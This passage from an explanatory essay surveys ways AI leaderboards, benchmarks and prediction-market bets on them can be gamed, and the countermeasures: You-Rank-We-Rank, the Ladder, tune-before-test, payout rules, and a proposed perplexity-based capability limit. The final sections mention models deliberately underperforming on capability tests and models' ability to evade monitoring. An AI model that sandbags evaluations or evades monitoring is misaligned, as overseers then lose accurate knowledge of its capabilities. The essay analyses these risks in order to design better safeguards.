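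The guarantee is approximate. A developer can gain only a little by doing anything other than entering each of its distinct models once, whatever order it reports. The possible gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. In the simulations, copies gained essentially nothing on average under the new rule, though a few models still rose by about two places.

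The rule also made the simulated rankings more accurate, often by tens of swaps between neighboring models. Developers didn't have to rank their own models perfectly. The advantage disappeared only when correcting their rankings would have taken about as many swaps as there were models.

But an honest developer can lose out. Suppose a company has a closed model, A, and a slightly weaker open-weight model, B, that could win the open-weight leaderboard. If A is unlucky in the votes, its low score pulls B's down too, so the company might rank B above A to protect B's score. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard. This removes the incentive to misrank the models but can put the same two models in different orders on different leaderboards. Another version ignores the developer's ranking when the two models' error bars don't overlap, so a wrong ranking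 can't override strong evidence from the votes.

Under You-Rank-We-Rank, a patient developer could still enter one copy, wait for its score, then enter another copy ranked above it, and repeat this until a copy got a lucky score. The rule also doesn't affect a developer that tests 27 versions privately and publishes one, because only one public model is left to rank. Counting only votes cast after release removes the luck in that case. Nor would the rule stop someone from entering copies of a different model to lower the scores of a target's rivals, as Fleisig and colleagues did in their simulations, because lowering the copies' scores afterward doesn't undo the rivals' losses to them.

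Nobody appears to have tried You-Rank-We-Rank on a live leaderboard. Arena could try it with little effort, since it would need only a short list from each developer and one more step in its calculation.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting scores on fixed-question tests for luck and publishing a range of plausible ranks for each model. It uses the bootstrap, which draws many imitation test sets from the real questions, with repeats allowed, to measure how much the results depend on which questions were included. It also groups models into tiers so readers don't mistake a tiny lead for a real one. The method assumes a fixed set of models, so it can't correct for versions a developer tried and left out.

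### Repeated tests and the Ladder

Even a held-out test leaks information if developers can take it many times. Kaggle, a website that has hosted machine-learning competitions since 2010, has long faced this problem. Participants typically receive the test questions without the answers and submit predictions. Kaggle uses some of the answers to calculate a public leaderboard during the competition and saves the rest for the final ranking.

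Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how someone who knows nothing about the subject could climb the public leaderboard. Suppose it uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps the 500 or so that scored above 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote among them. The sets that the attacker keeps are right only about 50.6% of the time on average, but many small advantages add up. The majority vote should score about

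$$\Phi\left(2 \times 0.0063 \times \sqrt{500}\right) \approx 61\%$$

on the public leaderboard, where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve. On any other questions it would still score 50%. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack, Kaggle's method produced a badly inflated public score. Kaggle did round its scores, but to five decimal places, which is much too fine to hide the information the attacker needs.

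Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a participant a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a series of submissions might look like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.4% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 71% |

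The participant can't tell that the second submission did better than the third, and the attack depends on many such small comparisons. Each time a random guess does succeed, the next one needs a higher score to succeed.

Blum and Hardt prove that with *k* submissions and *n* questions, the error under Kaggle's method can grow as √(*k*/*n*), while the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log *k*/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by about 1.3. They also prove that no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*). Luck will always account for part of the best score among many submissions, so a final test on unused questions is still worthwhile.

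They then applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photos. This version set its margin automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. The results were nearly the same as Kaggle's, and in the top ten of the final ranking, only the teams in sixth and eighth place swapped. But there had been little overfitting in that competition, so the experiment shows that the Ladder does little harm when people behave well. The evidence that it stops an attack comes from the proof and the simulation.

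Later work suggests that the photo competition was typical. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final scores across more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting. Blum and Hardt had already suggested that competitions might avoid overfitting if people use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their last one, since they are then more or less following the Ladder on their own.

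AI leaderboards are less safe from gaming than Kaggle competitions. Kaggle awards its prizes on the final ranking, so a team usually gains little by overfitting to the public one. An AI developer can benefit from advertising its public score, and often nobody runs a second test that could take that benefit away.

Participants can weaken the Ladder by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that keeping the error below ε with *M* accounts takes a number of test questions roughly proportional to

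$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

Ten accounts require about ten times as many questions as one, and halving the error requires eight times as many. Multiple accounts should be less of a problem for AI leaderboards than for Kaggle, because posing as ten companies is harder for a large developer than opening ten accounts is for a student.

Keeping the questions secret is harder. A developer that runs its own model during the test receives every question and could pay experts to answer them before the next round. To prevent this, the organizer can run the model on its own computers, if the developer agrees to hand the model over, or keep writing new questions. New questions are expensive for a test as difficult as FrontierMath.

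### Giving every model the same practice

A secret test also doesn't stop a developer from training its model on thousands of similar questions. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) examines whether a different testing procedure could make such training pointless.

In their model, each developer receives a reward that depends on its rank and pays for any training aimed at the test. A developer in place *r* gains by overtaking the one just above it whenever

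$$c(e) < R_{r-1} - R_r,$$

where *e* is the extra training needed, *c*(*e*) is its cost, and *R* is the reward for each place. If this holds for even one pair of neighbors, the competition never settles down. When nobody trains for the test, somebody has a reason to start, and once they do, a rival has a reason to respond. In the language of game theory, there is no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer can do better by changing only its own plan.

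One proposed solution is tune-before-test, an existing method in which the organizer trains every model on the same practice questions before testing it. The first few practice questions help a model most, so this shared training lets an unprepared model catch up with a well-prepared one and leaves both with little to gain from more practice.

Chen and colleagues measured this on five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, using a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Without common practice, 18 additional training steps of eight examples each were enough for one model to overtake the next. After all the models had 500 steps of practice, the second-largest would have needed another 5,890 to catch the largest. After 3,000 steps of practice, changing any rank would have taken at least 384,668 more steps, or more than three million examples.

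The researchers got that last figure by fitting curves to training runs of only 3,000 steps and extrapolating to 128 times the range of the data. It is good evidence that overtaking becomes very hard, but the exact number is unreliable. I am just as wary of their estimate that about four common steps could remove the incentive for one pair of models, because it depends on the shape of a fitted curve at its very beginning.

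The proof assumes an idealized competition in which one number can describe a model's general ability, a stronger model keeps its advantage as the target score rises, and scores contain no random error. Under those assumptions, enough shared practice produces a stable result in which nobody trains specially for the test and the models rank in order of ability. At the top of a real leaderboard, where a few points of random error can decide the order, developers would still have other ways to gain.

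Tune-before-test also requires computing time for every model, and the organizer needs permission to train models that developers normally keep to themselves. The resulting score partly measures how well a model learns from practice, but most customers will use the model as sold. The method works best alongside a held-out test, because it would not stop a developer that had trained on the actual answers. Practice on similar questions teaches rivals the format but not those answers.

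### Contracts that are harder to rig

Chen and colleagues' condition also explains why bets on first place are so tempting to rig, because the whole payout depends on the difference between first and second. An exchange can make the payout less sensitive to tiny changes, as Polymarket did for Bitcoin by averaging the price over a minute. For bets on Arena, it could split the dollar payout among all the models whose error bars put them in contention for first. Kalshi already splits the payout for exact ties on LiveBench.

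If three models shared first place, each of their contracts would pay 33 cents, and swapping the order of the three wouldn't change the payouts. A rigger would have to push one model out of the group, which would raise the payout on the other two to 50 cents. This would be harder than rigging a winner-take-all contract and would earn less. However, many contracts would end in a split, which traders might find dull.

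Delaying payouts gives the publisher time to find false votes or streams and costs honest traders little. At 4% annual interest, waiting a week for $10,000 costs about $8. If the extra week raised the chance of catching a rigger in time from 20% to 60%, the rigger's chance of getting away with it would halve.

Delaying settlement helps only if later corrections to the leaderboard count, and under Kalshi's current terms they don't. Arena would also have to recalculate the ranking as of the deadline, without the false votes, because new models and votes could change the result if the exchange just used the leaderboard from a week later. A fixed end to the review period would stop losing traders from demanding repeated rechecks.

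**Limiting the prize to the cost of an attack.** A rigger who holds *n* one-dollar contracts and raises their chance of paying by Δ*p* gains *n* × Δ*p* dollars on average. Rigging therefore loses money if

$$n < \frac{\text{cost of the cheapest attack}}{\Delta p}.$$

Estimates of the cost of the new questions needed to move one model to first place ranged from about $6,900 to $453,000. If the attack raised the model's chance of first place by 50 percentage points, the safe limit would be 13,800 contracts at the lowest estimate and 906,000 at the highest. An exchange can't choose a sensible limit without knowing which estimate is closer to the true cost, and only Arena has the data to narrow the range.

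Traders can also easily get around an individual limit by using friends, extra accounts or a second exchange. A limit on the whole market would be safer, but a cap of 13,800 contracts would leave hardly any market. No limit of this kind works against an employee who can move a launch date at almost no cost. Kalshi's $25,000 accountability level may draw attention to a large position, but its terms don't tie that figure to the cost of rigging Arena.

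**Clauses about manipulation.** A clause that cancels the contract and refunds everyone if the published result is found to be rigged would give losing traders a reason to rig it clumsily enough to get caught. For example, if a trader paid 60 cents each for 10,000 contracts that have since fallen to 2 cents, the contracts are worth $200, but a cancellation would return $6,000.

Settling on the corrected figure avoids this problem. If the publisher can't produce one, the exchange could pay everyone the market price from just before the suspected manipulation began, which would give the losing trader about $200. Someone would still have to decide when the manipulation began. A clause could also let the exchange withhold a manipulator's winnings, but the exchange would have to prove who was responsible, which nobody has done publicly for "Earrings".

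To enforce its bans on trading by insiders, Kalshi has to check where its members work. A check at sign-up would stop careless employees, and a false answer would help prove that someone knowingly broke the rules. The check would miss people who changed jobs later unless Kalshi repeated it, and it would not reveal an employee's spouse or friend who traded on a tip.

Developers are better placed than exchanges to police insider betting, because they know who has seen a private test score or can influence a launch. They can also impose a larger penalty than most exchanges. If losing a job would cost an employee $500,000, a bet with an expected profit of $25,000 isn't worthwhile once the chance of dismissal exceeds 5%. Even that chance is hard to achieve if the employee bets in someone else's name.

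### When a low reading is the prize

Leaderboards reward developers for making their models look strong. A limit on capability would instead tempt them to understate what their models can do, just as Gujarat's factories had an incentive to understate their pollution.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested such a limit on November 22, 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing AI models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, then

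$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

A lower loss means better predictions and usually a more capable model. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began solving open math problems, a drop in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the proposed agreement, developers would not go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

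Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Capability scores from Anthropic's internal index show how much this can matter for OpenAI's models:

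| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable by this index. The losses for GPT-4o and o3 come from Lorica's comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

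Kaplan's second objection, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a developer could game the limit at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. For example, it might leave most computer code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage that doesn't count. The third objection is that developers held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

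Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the objections are good, and outside evidence supports the first. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that when their perplexity stayed the same, open-weight reasoning models improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. That could still be valuable to people who need time to improve safety.

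In OpenAI's defense, Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. Lorica notes that perplexity has remained a good guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But for most of that time, developers had a strong incentive to minimize loss, so perplexity's past reliability is little evidence of how reliable it would be once a low loss could force a company to stop.

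The stakes would be large. OpenAI's leaders wrote that a September pause in training and evaluating its top models came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief. But each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. Neither of OpenAI's two essays on the proposal names an outside verifier.

An independent evaluator could stop companies from choosing convenient test material by running every company's model on the same secret collection of text. The evaluator would have to calculate the loss per character, because different models divide text into different fragments. However, a secret test can't stop a model from doing badly on purpose or a developer from temporarily weakening the model.

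Kaplan therefore wants to track finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, and suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Developers could understate these measures too, for instance by making little effort to bring out a model's full abilities. Giving every model the same practice before testing might help here as well, because a sudden large improvement after a little training would give the evaluator reason to suspect that the model had been capable all along.

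### How the designs compare

Few of these designs have been tried on real people with money at stake. The best evidence is for random assignment of auditors, which was tested in a proper experiment, and for average-price settlement, which researchers could compare with the rule it replaced.

| Design | Gaming it targets | Evidence | Remaining gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| You-Rank-We-Rank | Several copies of a model entered together | Proof and simulations based on Arena's scores | Copies entered one at a time; copies of other models |
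| Fresh votes only | Lucky scores from private tests | Statistical theory | Less precise scores at launch |
| Held-out test | Memorized answers | Long use on Kaggle | Learning the test's format; leaks |
| The Ladder | Learning from repeated scores | Proof, a simulated attack and one set of real submissions | Multiple accounts |
| Tune-before-test | Practice on similar questions | Theory and training runs on one family of models | Closed models; memorized answers |
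| Account limits and bot checks | False votes | Simulations on old Arena votes | Attackers who pay real people |
| SPEC and MLPerf rules | Products tuned to a known test | Long use in the computer industry | Narrow tuning that reviewers miss |
| Random assignment of auditors | Lenient checks by paid auditors | Randomized experiment in Gujarat | Judgments that nobody can measure again |
| Average-price settlement | Brief pushes to a price | Before-and-after comparison on Polymarket | False votes, which persist |
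| Split payouts | Small changes in a close race | Simulations of how hard it is to separate error bars | Pushing a rival out of the tied group |
| Delayed settlement | Manipulation that the publisher finds late | The "Earrings" case | Manipulation that nobody finds |
| Limits tied to attack cost | Rigging for a large bet | Arithmetic only | Unknown attack costs; insiders |
| Insider bans and employment checks | Betting by people who know or control the result | One known dismissal at an AI company | Bets placed through friends or relatives |
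| Capability limits with outside measurement | Making a model look weak | None yet | Deliberate underperformance; gains from later training |
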